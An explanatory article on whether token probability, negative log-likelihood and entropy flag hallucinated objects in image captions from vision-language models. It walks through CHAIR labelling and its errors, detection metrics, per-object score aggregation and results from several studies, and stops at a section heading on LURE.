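# Token confidence and entropy as signals of hallucinated objects in image captions

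## What is a hallucinated object, and what do token probability and entropy measure?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text. A common use is captioning, in which the model describes a photograph. The description sometimes names an object that is not in the photograph. Researchers call this object hallucination, and the object a hallucinated or invented object. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. A captioning model of the time wrote that she was sitting on a bench, but the photograph showed no bench.

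Such errors matter most to readers who cannot check the picture. Visually impaired people differ in whether they want a caption to be thorough or correct, according to earlier research cited by Rohrbach and colleagues. Those who want correctness have reason to worry about invented objects.

To write each word, a captioning model computes a probability for every word that could come next, so obtaining these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. If a model gave lower probabilities to the objects it invents than to the objects it describes correctly, a program could use them to flag doubtful words without a second model or a person looking at the image. To test this, researchers need a precise account of what the probabilities measure and a way to decide which objects in a caption are invented, though the usual way makes mistakes.

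### How a model writes a caption

Vision-language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, and a rarer word may take several. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of these models. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a projector converts them into the form that the language part uses for words. The layers of the language part then process the image vectors together with the prompt (for example "Describe this image in detail") and the caption so far.

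The result is one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token with logit $z_i$ it computes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

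The model then chooses one token, adds it to the caption and repeats the computation for the next position, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In greedy decoding, it always chooses the most probable token. Chen and colleagues use greedy decoding with a limit of 512 tokens for their main results. The alternative is sampling, in which the model draws a token at random, weighted by probability, and so sometimes chooses an improbable one.

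Each token depends on the tokens before it, so an error becomes part of the input for every later token. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this on a 2018 captioning model. They made a second version that gave every object absent from the image a probability close to zero, so the two versions wrote the same words until the original named an absent object. After that object, the following words differed 47.3% of the time.

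### Token probability, negative log-likelihood and entropy

Let $x$ stand for the image and the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the caption up to that point. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it actually wrote, $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{NLL}_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

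A token with probability 1 has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0, and the NLL grows as the probability shrinks. NLL and token probability therefore carry the same information, but a higher NLL means less confidence.

Entropy takes in the whole vocabulary $V$ at one step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of all the tokens the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that maximum is about 10.4 nats.

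Two made-up distributions show how the two measures relate. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. If the model writes the likely token, the NLL is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 plus ten times 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.555 nats. Now suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. The NLL is 0.693 whichever token the model writes, and the entropy is also 0.693.

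| Distribution | Token written | NLL | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | the one at 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.555 |
| One token at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | one of those at 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.555 |
| Two tokens at 0.5 | either | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One token at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 | the one at 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.649 |

The top two rows have the same distribution and differ only in the written word. The NLL rises from 0.105 to 4.605 while the entropy doesn't change, because NLL depends only on the probability of the written word and entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens. The bottom two rows have the same NLL, but the entropy is almost four times as high in the last row, where the remaining probability is spread over fifty tokens.

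Under greedy decoding, the case in the second row cannot happen because the model always writes the most probable token. The NLL also can never exceed the entropy, because entropy is the probability-weighted average NLL over all possible tokens, and no token has a lower NLL than the top one. The two scores are therefore closely related, but entropy adds information about the less probable tokens.

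Both measures describe uncertainty about the next token, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about what the image contains. The two tokens at 0.5 could be "cat" and "dog", where the uncertainty is about which animal is there, or "sofa" and "couch", two names for one piece of furniture that is plainly in view. The NLL and the entropy are 0.693 in both cases. A high probability is ambiguous too, because it depends on the text so far as well as on the image. Rohrbach and colleagues show the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image that contains no fork. A language model with no access to the image also ranked "fork" first for the final word. This expectation from text alone, known as the language prior, can make the name of an absent object likely.

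An output-only score, such as NLL or entropy, uses only the model's output probabilities. Chen and colleagues call such methods black box. An internal-signal score, which they call white box, also uses attention weights or hidden states (the intermediate vectors inside the network).

### How CHAIR labels an object

To test whether models are less certain about the objects they hallucinate, researchers need to label each object mentioned in thousands of captions as present or hallucinated. The standard procedure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs for which annotators wrote captions and outlined and named objects of 80 kinds. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" illustrates the procedure.

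1. The program lists the objects that are in the image. It takes the names of all outlined objects and adds any of the 80 kinds that the human-written captions mention.
2. It splits the model's caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
3. It looks the words up in a list of synonyms for the 80 kinds. "Woman" becomes *person*, while "cell phone" and "bench" are kinds already. A rule for two-word names prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog.
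4. It compares the two lists. *Person* and *cell phone* are in the image, so they get the label real. *Bench* is missing from the image's list, so it gets the label hallucinated.

Step 1 uses two sources because each misses some objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which caption writers also call tables. Captions leave out many objects that are in the scene. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and that the additional hallucinations were counted by mistake.

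CHAIR then yields two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

For the bench caption, the instance-level rate, CHAIRi, is 1/3 (0.33), and the sentence-level rate, CHAIRs, is 1. Another model's caption, which said only that the woman was talking on a cell phone, scored 0 on both. Yet CIDEr, an established measure of how closely a caption matches human ones, ranked the bench caption higher, at 0.87 versus 0.54.

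Longer captions have more chances to contain a hallucinated object, so the sentence-level rates of old and new models are hard to compare directly. In 2018 a caption was a single sentence of about nine words, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the main test set contained a hallucinated object. Current models write paragraphs, so *MetaToken* (2024) defines the rate over whole captions. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), which presents a method for removing hallucinated objects during caption generation, reports 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, and 57.8% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Their captions averaged 118 and 402 tokens, respectively. Their instance-level rates, 14.0% and 9.5%, are not far from the 2018 range of 5.4% to 12.9%.

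For studying confidence, the labels on individual objects matter more than either CHAIR rate. *MetaToken* uses CHAIR to label each object 0 if it is real and 1 if it is hallucinated. Researchers can then compare the label with the NLL or entropy of the word, once they have a rule for names that span several tokens and for objects that a caption mentions more than once.

### Where the labels go wrong

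CHAIR matches strings without considering context. The best-known error involves the word "orange". COCO has a category for the fruit, so CHAIR counts a caption that mentions an orange jacket as hallucinating an orange. Chen and colleagues found many such cases in the captions of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, and they left the word out of their main analyses. In another of their examples, a caption of an empty park calls it a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, and CHAIR records hallucinated people, although the caption never claims that anyone is there. They also note that words quoted from a printed T-shirt can count as objects. Wang and Lai add errors from verb forms ("seated" and "tied" become *seat* and *tie*) and negations ("no dog" counts as a dog).

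The effect of these miscounts depends on the model. Wang and Lai counted three types (the colour orange, verb forms and negations), which made up 9 of the 431 hallucinated objects that CHAIR reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 2%. For Qwen3-VL-8B they made up 127 of 440, or 29%, and the share was about the same for the later Qwen3.5-9B. A researcher who moves from the old model to the new ones without correcting the labels therefore works with much noisier data. This noise probably also makes confidence look like a worse signal of hallucination than it is. A model that describes an orange jacket may well be confident and correct about the colour, but the label counts the word as a hallucinated object.

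Chen and colleagues checked whether such noise affected their own comparison of detection methods. They gave each caption and its list of objects to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to mark words that did not refer to an object in the image. For three of the six vision-language models, this removed 10–15% of the objects, but the relative performance of the methods stayed the same.

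Incomplete annotation causes another kind of false alarm, in which a correct caption is labeled a hallucination because it names an object that no annotator outlined or mentioned. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) identifies missing annotations as the main source of label errors in COCO. A substantial share comes from crowds, where annotators drew one large box around many objects. These cases should affect CHAIR less than a single overlooked cup would, because CHAIR only checks whether a category is present, and a crowd box still carries the category's name. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are definitely absent from objects whose presence nobody can verify from the image, but CHAIR has no label for the uncertain cases.

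CHAIR also misses real errors. It checks which kinds of object a caption mentions but not how many of each, so a caption with one person on the left and one on the right passes even if the photograph shows a single person. It also doesn't check anything outside its 80 kinds. Wang and Lai's results on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with its own object list, suggest how much a fixed list can miss. On 500 of these images, Claude Opus 5.5 judged every noun that Qwen3-VL-8B had written, in two separate runs. Both runs agreed that 312 objects were absent, and 153 of these, almost half, were not on AMBER's list.

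### Hallucination rate, AUROC and AUPRC

The hallucination rate is the share of scored objects that are hallucinated. It can differ widely from CHAIRi for the same captions. Wang and Lai count only the first mention of each object in a caption, and found that 431 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,663 objects (26%) were hallucinated, compared with a CHAIRi of 14.0%. A likely explanation, from *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), is that captions tend to mention a hallucinated object once but repeat real ones. Each repetition of a real object adds to the total number of mentions, which lowers CHAIRi but doesn't affect a rate based on first mentions.

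Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because most objects in captions are real. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that a rule that calls every object real would be right over 84% of the time on their data but would never find a hallucinated one. Researchers mostly report two other measures, neither of which requires choosing a cut-off between suspicious and unsuspicious scores.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose two hallucinated objects have NLLs of 2.0 and 0.6, and four real ones have 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated object has the higher NLL in seven of the eight possible pairs of a hallucinated and a real object, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%.

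AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated objects that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from the most suspicious object and average the precision at each hallucinated one. In the example, the first object is hallucinated, so the precision there is 100%. The other hallucinated object is third, and two of the first three objects are hallucinated, so the precision there is 67%. The AUPRC is the average of the two, about 83%.

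AUROC and AUPRC behave differently when hallucinated objects are rare. If the example contained ten copies of each real object, the AUROC would still be 87.5%, but the AUPRC would fall to 58%, because catching both hallucinated objects would also mean flagging ten real ones. AUPRC is therefore closer to what a person checking the flags would experience.

Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that rate. In Chen and colleagues' data, the hallucination rates of six models on COCO images ranged from 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B-it to 26.2% for InstructBLIP-7B. On Objects365, another collection of annotated photographs, the same models had rates between 34.4% and 43.7%. An AUPRC of 45% would be about three times the guessing level for Gemma on COCO but barely above it for Qwen3-VL-8B on Objects365. The guessing level also depends on which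 class a study treats as the target. Zohrabi and colleagues code real objects as 1 and hallucinated objects as 0, the reverse of *MetaToken*. With real objects as the target, the guessing level for Gemma on COCO would be 84.9%.

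## How are token scores turned into one score per object?

CHAIR gives each object in a caption a single label, real or hallucinated, but a model may write "refrigerator" in three tokens, each with its own probability, and may mention the refrigerator again two sentences later. To compare confidence with the labels, researchers have to reduce these probabilities to one score per object, and the method they choose can change which objects look suspicious.

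The computation has five steps:

1. Find the words in the caption that name objects.
2. Find the tokens that make up each of these words.
3. Compute a score for each token, such as its NLL or entropy.
4. Combine the scores of the tokens within a word.
5. Combine the scores of repeated mentions of the same object.

### Finding the word and its tokens

Because CHAIR reports *person* for "woman", the program has to remember which word led to each label and where in the caption it was.

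A plain text search for the object's name can match part of a longer word. "Table" is part of "tablecloth", and "car" is part of "carrot". In the caption "A red tablecloth covers the table", a search for "table" stops at "tablecloth", and the table gets the score of a different word. Searching the tokens instead of the text may not help, because a model's vocabulary may split "tablecloth" into "table" and "cloth", and "table" then looks like an exact match. The program should accept only whole words.

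Even a whole word may not be a noun, like "orange" in "orange jacket". In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) added part-of-speech taggers to CHAIR to remove words that were not nouns.

Many vocabularies also have several tokens for the same word. "Cup" with a capital letter, "cup" after a space and "cup" after a bracket can be three different tokens, so a program that looks for only one misses some mentions. A safer method is to turn each token back into text, note which characters of the caption it covers, and select the tokens that overlap the object word.

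The last pitfall is reading a token's scores one position too late. A model computes the probabilities for a token before writing it, so they are in the output at the preceding position. A program that reads the output at the position of "cup" gets the model's uncertainty about whatever comes after "cup".

### Choosing a score for each token

The most common choice is negative log-likelihood (NLL). *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses it as its "uncertainty score". *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses NLL and entropy as baselines. *TruthLens* (2026) also computes entropy from the distribution at a single token position.

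*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with entropy and three other output-only scores.

**Maximum probability** is the probability of the most likely token at a given decoding step, even if the model writes a different one. A low value suggests that the object may be hallucinated. Under greedy decoding, it equals the probability of the written token, so it ranks objects exactly as negative log-likelihood (NLL) does.

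**The top-two margin** is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up. A small margin means the top token had a close competitor. If "cat" has a probability of 0.50 and "dog" 0.45, the margin is 0.05. If "cat" has 0.50 and fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the margin is 0.49. The NLL of "cat" is 0.693 in both cases.

**Energy** uses the logits, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

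$$E = -\ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

A higher energy suggests a hallucination. Unlike the other scores, energy depends on the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities but an energy of −12.41. Researchers originally proposed energy for detecting inputs unlike the training data, on the theory that familiar inputs produce larger logits. Petryk and colleagues also tried the logit of the written token on its own. This logit equals the negative of the sum of the energy and the NLL, so it combines the two scores.

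None of these scores separates the influence of the image from that of the text. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues show how to do this in principle. Let $o$ be the object word, $I$ the image, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the caption so far. The quantity of interest is

$$\ln p(o \mid I, x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(o \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the amount that seeing the image adds to the word's log probability. Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.50 without it, while "kite" has 0.40 with the image and 0.01 without it. By NLL, "kite" is the more doubtful word. But the image adds 3.69 to the log probability of "kite" and only 0.18 to that of "fork", which the model would probably have written anyway. Computing the difference directly takes another run of the model without the image. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues avoid this cost by estimating the two kinds of support from the model's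 hidden states and word vectors, which makes theirs an internal-signal score.

### When several words fit the same object

A captioning model assigns probabilities to words rather than objects, so the probability of an object with several names is split among them. Suppose a photograph shows a drinking vessel, and the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.35, "mug" 0.30 and "glass" 0.25, with 0.01 for each of ten unrelated tokens. The NLL of "cup" alone is 1.05, which makes the object look uncertain even though most of the probability is on names for a vessel. Pooling the three names gives a probability of 0.90 and an NLL of 0.105.

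| Score | Names counted separately | Names pooled |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of "cup" | 1.050 | 0.105 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.536 | 0.555 |
| Top-two margin | 0.05 | 0.89 |

Splitting makes the object look more doubtful on all three scores. Energy doesn't change, because it depends only on the sum over all tokens.

Pooling the probabilities of synonyms requires a list of which words count as the same object. That list is hard to write because "glass" can also mean a window or a material, and COCO has separate categories for cups and wine glasses. Pooling synonyms also doesn't account for competition from words that don't name objects. After "next to a", the model might give "cup" a probability of 0.40, "small" 0.35 and "white" 0.20. The NLL of "cup" is then 0.92, even though "small" or "white" might well have led to "cup" one word later. A high NLL can therefore reflect uncertainty about the object,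 its name or the structure of the sentence.

### What temperature and sampling change

Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1, 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.51 at temperature 2.

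Changing the temperature preserves the order of tokens within a step, but it can change the order of objects across a caption. For example, "dog" may have a probability of 0.55 at one step, with one competitor at 0.45, while "bench" has 0.50 at another step, with fifty competitors at 0.01 each. At temperature 1, "bench" is slightly more suspicious, with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.69 against 0.60 for "dog". At temperature 0.5, the fifty small probabilities almost vanish, and "dog" becomes far more suspicious, with an NLL of 0.51 against 0.02 for "bench". Two studies can therefore rank the same objects differently if one computes scores before applying the temperature and the other afterwards.

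Some sampling methods also remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. If only "cup", "mug" and "glass" remain, the probability of "cup" rises from 0.35 to 0.39 and the entropy falls from 1.54 to 1.09 nats, even though the model has no new information about the image. Computing scores from the original logits avoids these changes.

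Sampling an improbable token raises the NLL but doesn't change the entropy, maximum probability, margin or energy at that step. Beam search, which keeps several partial captions and ranks them by their total log probability, can also produce tokens that weren't the most likely at their step.

### Combining the tokens of one word

Suppose a model writes "refrigerator" in three tokens with probabilities of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99. Almost all the doubt is in the first token. Once the model has written the beginning of the word, the rest is a matter of spelling. Elsewhere in the caption it writes "cup" as one token with a probability of 0.60, and "baseball glove" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.35. "Baseball bat" was a close alternative to "baseball glove", so here the doubt is in the second token. These are the scores under four rules:

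| Rule | Refrigerator | Baseball glove | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of the first token | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Sum of the NLLs | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the NLLs | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| NLL of the least probable token | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.51 |

The refrigerator looks more likely to be hallucinated than the cup when scored by its first token, but less likely when scored by the mean, which averages its difficult token with two easy ones. The baseball glove moves in the opposite direction. It looks the least likely of the three objects to be hallucinated under the first-token score and the most likely under the mean.

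The sum of the token NLLs has the clearest meaning because it is the negative logarithm of the whole name's probability. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, which is 0.294 for "refrigerator". However, each additional token can only increase the sum. A name of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, has a sum of 0.53 and so looks slightly more doubtful than the cup, even though none of its tokens had a low probability.

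Scoring an object by its least probable token (the minimum probability, or equivalently the maximum NLL) picks up uncertainty anywhere in the object's name. This score depends less on name length than the sum does, although a longer name still has more chances to contain an improbable token. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies the same rules to models that control robots, describes the maximum as a measure of worst-case uncertainty and the mean as a smoother overall estimate.

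The maximum and the mean are also common for whole sentences. *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) computes both statistics for NLL and entropy, and *VIB-Probe* (2026) still uses the means as baselines. A sentence mean is too coarse for finding an invented object. If nineteen tokens each have an NLL of 0.1 and the object's token has 2.3, the mean is 0.21, compared with 0.10 for a sentence with no doubtful word. The sentence maximum would be 2.3, but in another sentence the maximum may come from an adjective or a verb.

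### First token and first mention

Recent comparisons mostly use only the score of the first token in an object's name. Chen and colleagues do this for NLL, entropy and the five internal-signal scores they test, and Zohrabi and colleagues do so too. *MetaToken* likewise uses the attention at the object's first token. Song and colleagues instead average the scores over all the tokens of a name.

Chen and colleagues adopt the first-token rule from earlier work without arguing for it, but it has clear advantages. The first token usually determines which object the model names, and later tokens often only complete the spelling. Using one token also makes the scores of long and short names comparable. Finally, methods based on internal signals have to read attention weights or hidden states at some position, and using the same position for every method keeps the comparison fair.

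The rule ignores uncertainty in later tokens, as in the baseball glove example. The probability of a first token covers every continuation that begins with it, so a high probability for "baseball" can combine the probabilities of "baseball glove", "baseball bat" and "baseball player". The effect is probably limited on COCO, where most of the 80 categories have short, common names. It should matter more for a vocabulary with many compound and technical terms.

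Averaging over repeated mentions raises a similar problem. Suppose a model hallucinates a dog and gives the word "dog" a probability of 0.40 at the first mention, then 0.95 and 0.98 in later sentences. The NLLs are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.33. A cup mentioned once with a probability of 0.60 has an NLL of 0.51, so the mean makes the dog seem less likely to be hallucinated than the cup. The model may be more confident in the later mentions only because the word is already in the caption.

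Chen and colleagues therefore score only the first occurrence of a word. This also prevents an object mentioned five times from counting five times in the results, which matters because captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Zohrabi and colleagues keep every mention as a separate case and record whether it is the first. *MetaToken* gives its classifier the number of times the object occurs in the caption.

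Scoring only the first mention ignores later evidence. A caption might correctly describe a cup on the table and then mention a nonexistent one beside the sink. CHAIR wouldn't detect this error either, because it doesn't count objects. The rule also needs a definition of a repeat. If a caption calls the same object a "couch" and later a "sofa", comparing words gives two first mentions, while comparing CHAIR categories gives one.

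Scoring an object's first mention is harder with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions a fork, the first "fork" in the caption is a repeat, and its high probability may reflect the reasoning rather than the image. A score for the first mention would then have to use the tokens in the reasoning text.

### An early test: choosing between captions

Petryk and colleagues showed in 2023 that the choice of aggregation rule could matter in practice. They took three sizes of OFA, an image-and-text model, ranging from 33 million to 930 million parameters, and trained them further on COCO captions. Their basic score was the softmax probability of each token in a caption. They combined these probabilities differently depending on the task, but always left out the end-of-caption token because earlier research had found its confidence unreliable.

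Winoground tests pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. When token scores were averaged over the whole caption, the largest model chose the correct image for a given caption in 27.0% of cases, compared with 10.25% for the original model's own image-caption matching score and 25% for guessing. For a test of verbs, only the scores of the verb's tokens were used, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 89.5%.

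Both results come from comparing one caption across two images, so word length and the expectations created by the text are the same for both images. When the task was to choose between two captions for one image, the average probability reached 29.25%, slightly below the matching score's 30.75%. Detecting hallucinated objects is closer to this harder task because it involves comparing different words in different sentences.

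For objects, Petryk and colleagues compared the minimum and the average of each object's token scores on validation data kept separate from the test images. The minimum worked better for softmax probabilities. Of the four output-only scores they compared, softmax probability did best, with an AUPRC of 99.07%, ahead of the raw logit, entropy and energy. That is only about 0.8 percentage points better than guessing, which would have scored about 98.3% because real objects were the target class and made up that share of the total. No cut-off on any of the four scores gave a group of objects that was at least 99.5% correct.

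They then trained a small network to estimate confidence by predicting whether the captioning model's next word matched a word that people had used at the same point. After "a dog", for example, the human captions for one image continued with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", so "standing" counted as wrong. The labels were imperfect, since a near-synonym such as "resting" would also have counted as wrong. The network used features of the image and the captioning model's hidden states, which makes its output an internal-signal score. It also used the words after the one it was scoring, which the captioning model did not have when it generated that word. For this learned score, the average over an object's tokens worked better than the minimum. The average had an AUPRC of 99.48% and identified about 60% of the real objects at a precision of 99.5%.

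Petryk and colleagues used the scores to choose between captions. Beam search produced 25 candidates for each image, ordered by total log probability. The program went down the list and chose the first caption in which every COCO object met a confidence threshold, or which mentioned no COCO object. If all 25 failed, it kept the original top caption. The threshold was the level at which 99% of the accepted objects in the validation data were real.

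The following table gives the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object:

| Model | Top caption | Chosen by softmax probability | Chosen by learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA Large | 2.79% | 1.81% | 1.74% |
| OFA Base | 3.78% | 2.47% | 2.05% |
| OFA Tiny | 11.01% | 9.87% | 8.79% |

Softmax probability alone cut the rate by about 35% for the two larger models but by only 10% for the smallest. For the largest model, the learned score added little. The learned score also used additional training data, so Petryk and colleagues tried giving these data to the captioning model instead. This lowered the rate to 2.20%, so more training could account for part of such an improvement, but both confidence scores lowered the rate further.

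With the largest model, the learned score corrected 252 of the 566 captions that contained a hallucinated object, and added one to only 38 of the 19,686 captions that had none. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell slightly, from 144.4 to 141.8. Some corrections replaced a specific word with a vaguer one, such as "car" with "vehicle" or "apples" with "fruit". The learned score also sometimes rejected a table that was in the image but missing from the annotations, so it had partly learned to predict such omissions.

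These figures come from short captions by models that made few errors to begin with. They show that confidence can help when a model has already produced a better alternative. Flagging objects in a single long caption is harder because there are no other candidates to choose from, so each object's score has to be informative on its own.

### Which scores are available without the model's weights?

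Anyone who runs an open model can obtain all its logits and compute any of these scores. Chen, Hasanebrahimi, Song and their colleagues all use such models in their experiments. Users of a commercial model have only what its interface returns, which can vary by model and by whether the request includes an image. If the interface returns only text, they can't compute any of the scores.

NLL requires only the log probability of each written token, whichever aggregation rule is used. The margin also requires the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step. Energy requires the raw logits, because the softmax removes information about their overall size.

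Calculating entropy exactly requires the whole distribution, but a list of the top tokens is enough to set bounds on it. In the earlier example, "cup" has a probability of 0.35, "mug" 0.30 and "glass" 0.25. If the interface returns only these three tokens, they contribute 1.08 nats. The missing 0.10 adds at least 0.23 nats, if it belongs to a single token, and at most 1.27, if it is spread evenly over the rest of a 32,000-token vocabulary. The true entropy is therefore between 1.31 and 2.34 nats, a range wide enough that it could easily change the ranking of two objects. The range shrinks as the listed tokens cover more of the total probability.

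When the captioning model's probabilities aren't available, a user can give the image and the finished caption to a second, open model and compute the probability it assigns to each word. Petryk and colleagues score given captions this way in their tests of word order and verbs. These scores measure the second model's confidence, so they might reveal an object that it doesn't recognise in the image, but they can't show whether the captioning model was uncertain.

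## Are invented objects written with lower probability and higher entropy?

Invented objects are, on average, written with lower probability and higher entropy than real ones. Researchers found this in the small captioning models of 2021 and the vision-language models of 2023, and measurements published in 2026 show the same pattern. But the scores of real and invented objects overlap, and part of the difference comes from grammar rather than uncertainty about the image.

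### The first measurements

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained four captioning models on COCO. The simplest received the image features only before writing the first word. Two others used attention, which lets a model weight parts of the image differently for each word. The fourth was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Xiao and Wang recorded the entropy at every object word, grouped these words into bands by entropy, and used the COCO synonym lists to calculate the share of hallucinated objects in each band.

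The share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy in all four models. The transformer hallucinated the least overall but had the highest hallucination rate among its most uncertain objects, so the same entropy can indicate different risks in different models.

Verbs followed the same pattern. Xiao and Wang checked 400 captions per model by hand for verbs that didn't suit the image. Where the entropy was 0.8 or less, three of the models made no errors and the transformer got 3.0% of its verbs wrong. Above 4.0, the highest band, error rates ranged from 22.0% to 43.8%, so most verbs were still right.

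In a few hand-picked examples, entropy was high when an object was hard to recognise, whether or not the caption named it correctly. One model wrote "cake" with an entropy of 0.09 for a couple cutting their wedding cake, but with an entropy of 5.29 for a picture in which candles in the background resembled cakes. It wrote "motorcycle" with an entropy of 4.80 for a real motorcycle covered in vines.

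Xiao and Wang explain why the link is loose by splitting the entropy into two sums. Let $V_h$ be the set of words that would be false at this point in the caption:

$$H = -\sum_{v \notin V_h} p(v) \ln p(v) \; - \sum_{v \in V_h} p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Only the sum over $V_h$ relates to hallucination. The other sum can be large when many words would be correct, as with "sofa" and "couch". The entropy can also be low when the model is wrong, because both sums are close to zero if one false word has nearly all the probability.

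### Spread within a model and disagreement between models

Xiao and Wang also divided entropy by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, since several words may be reasonable choices, and more training wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's weights, which arises because the training data don't fully determine what the model should predict.

To separate them, Xiao and Wang trained five copies of each model. If copy $m$ of $M$ has entropy $H_m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the copies' probability distributions, then

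$$u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H_m \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = H(\bar{p}) - u_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose three copies of a model choose among three words. If every copy gives each word a probability of 1/3, the aleatoric uncertainty is 1.10 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If instead each copy gives 0.98 to a different word and 0.01 to each of the other two, the average is still 1/3 for each word. But the aleatoric uncertainty is now only 0.11 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.99, because each copy is confident in a different word.

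Epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36 across the four models) than aleatoric uncertainty did (0.13 to 0.30), though all of these correlations are weak. For a single model, the formula assigns all the entropy to the aleatoric part, so one run of one model can't measure epistemic uncertainty. Training several copies of a large vision-language model to measure it would be very expensive.

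### Avoiding uncertain words and what it costs

If uncertain words are more often wrong, a captioning program could avoid them. Xiao and Wang tried this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the log probability that beam search uses to rank captions:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda \, u(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the caption's uncertainty, which can be total, aleatoric or epistemic, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one example, the caption "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table" included an invented table. A moderate penalty changed the caption to "a vase filled with lots of white flowers".

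The penalty lowered hallucination in all four models, but it also lowered CIDEr, the measure of similarity to human captions. The table shows the effect on one of the attention-based models:

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, λ = 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
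| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

A strong aleatoric penalty made more than a quarter of the captions generic. These were sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for", which the model could write with little uncertainty whatever the picture showed.

The epistemic penalty worked better but still removed many correct objects. If the percentages are shares of the objects mentioned, the strongest epistemic penalty removed about 670 real mentions and 170 hallucinated ones, a ratio of about four to one.

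### LURE: uncertainty, position and co-occurrence

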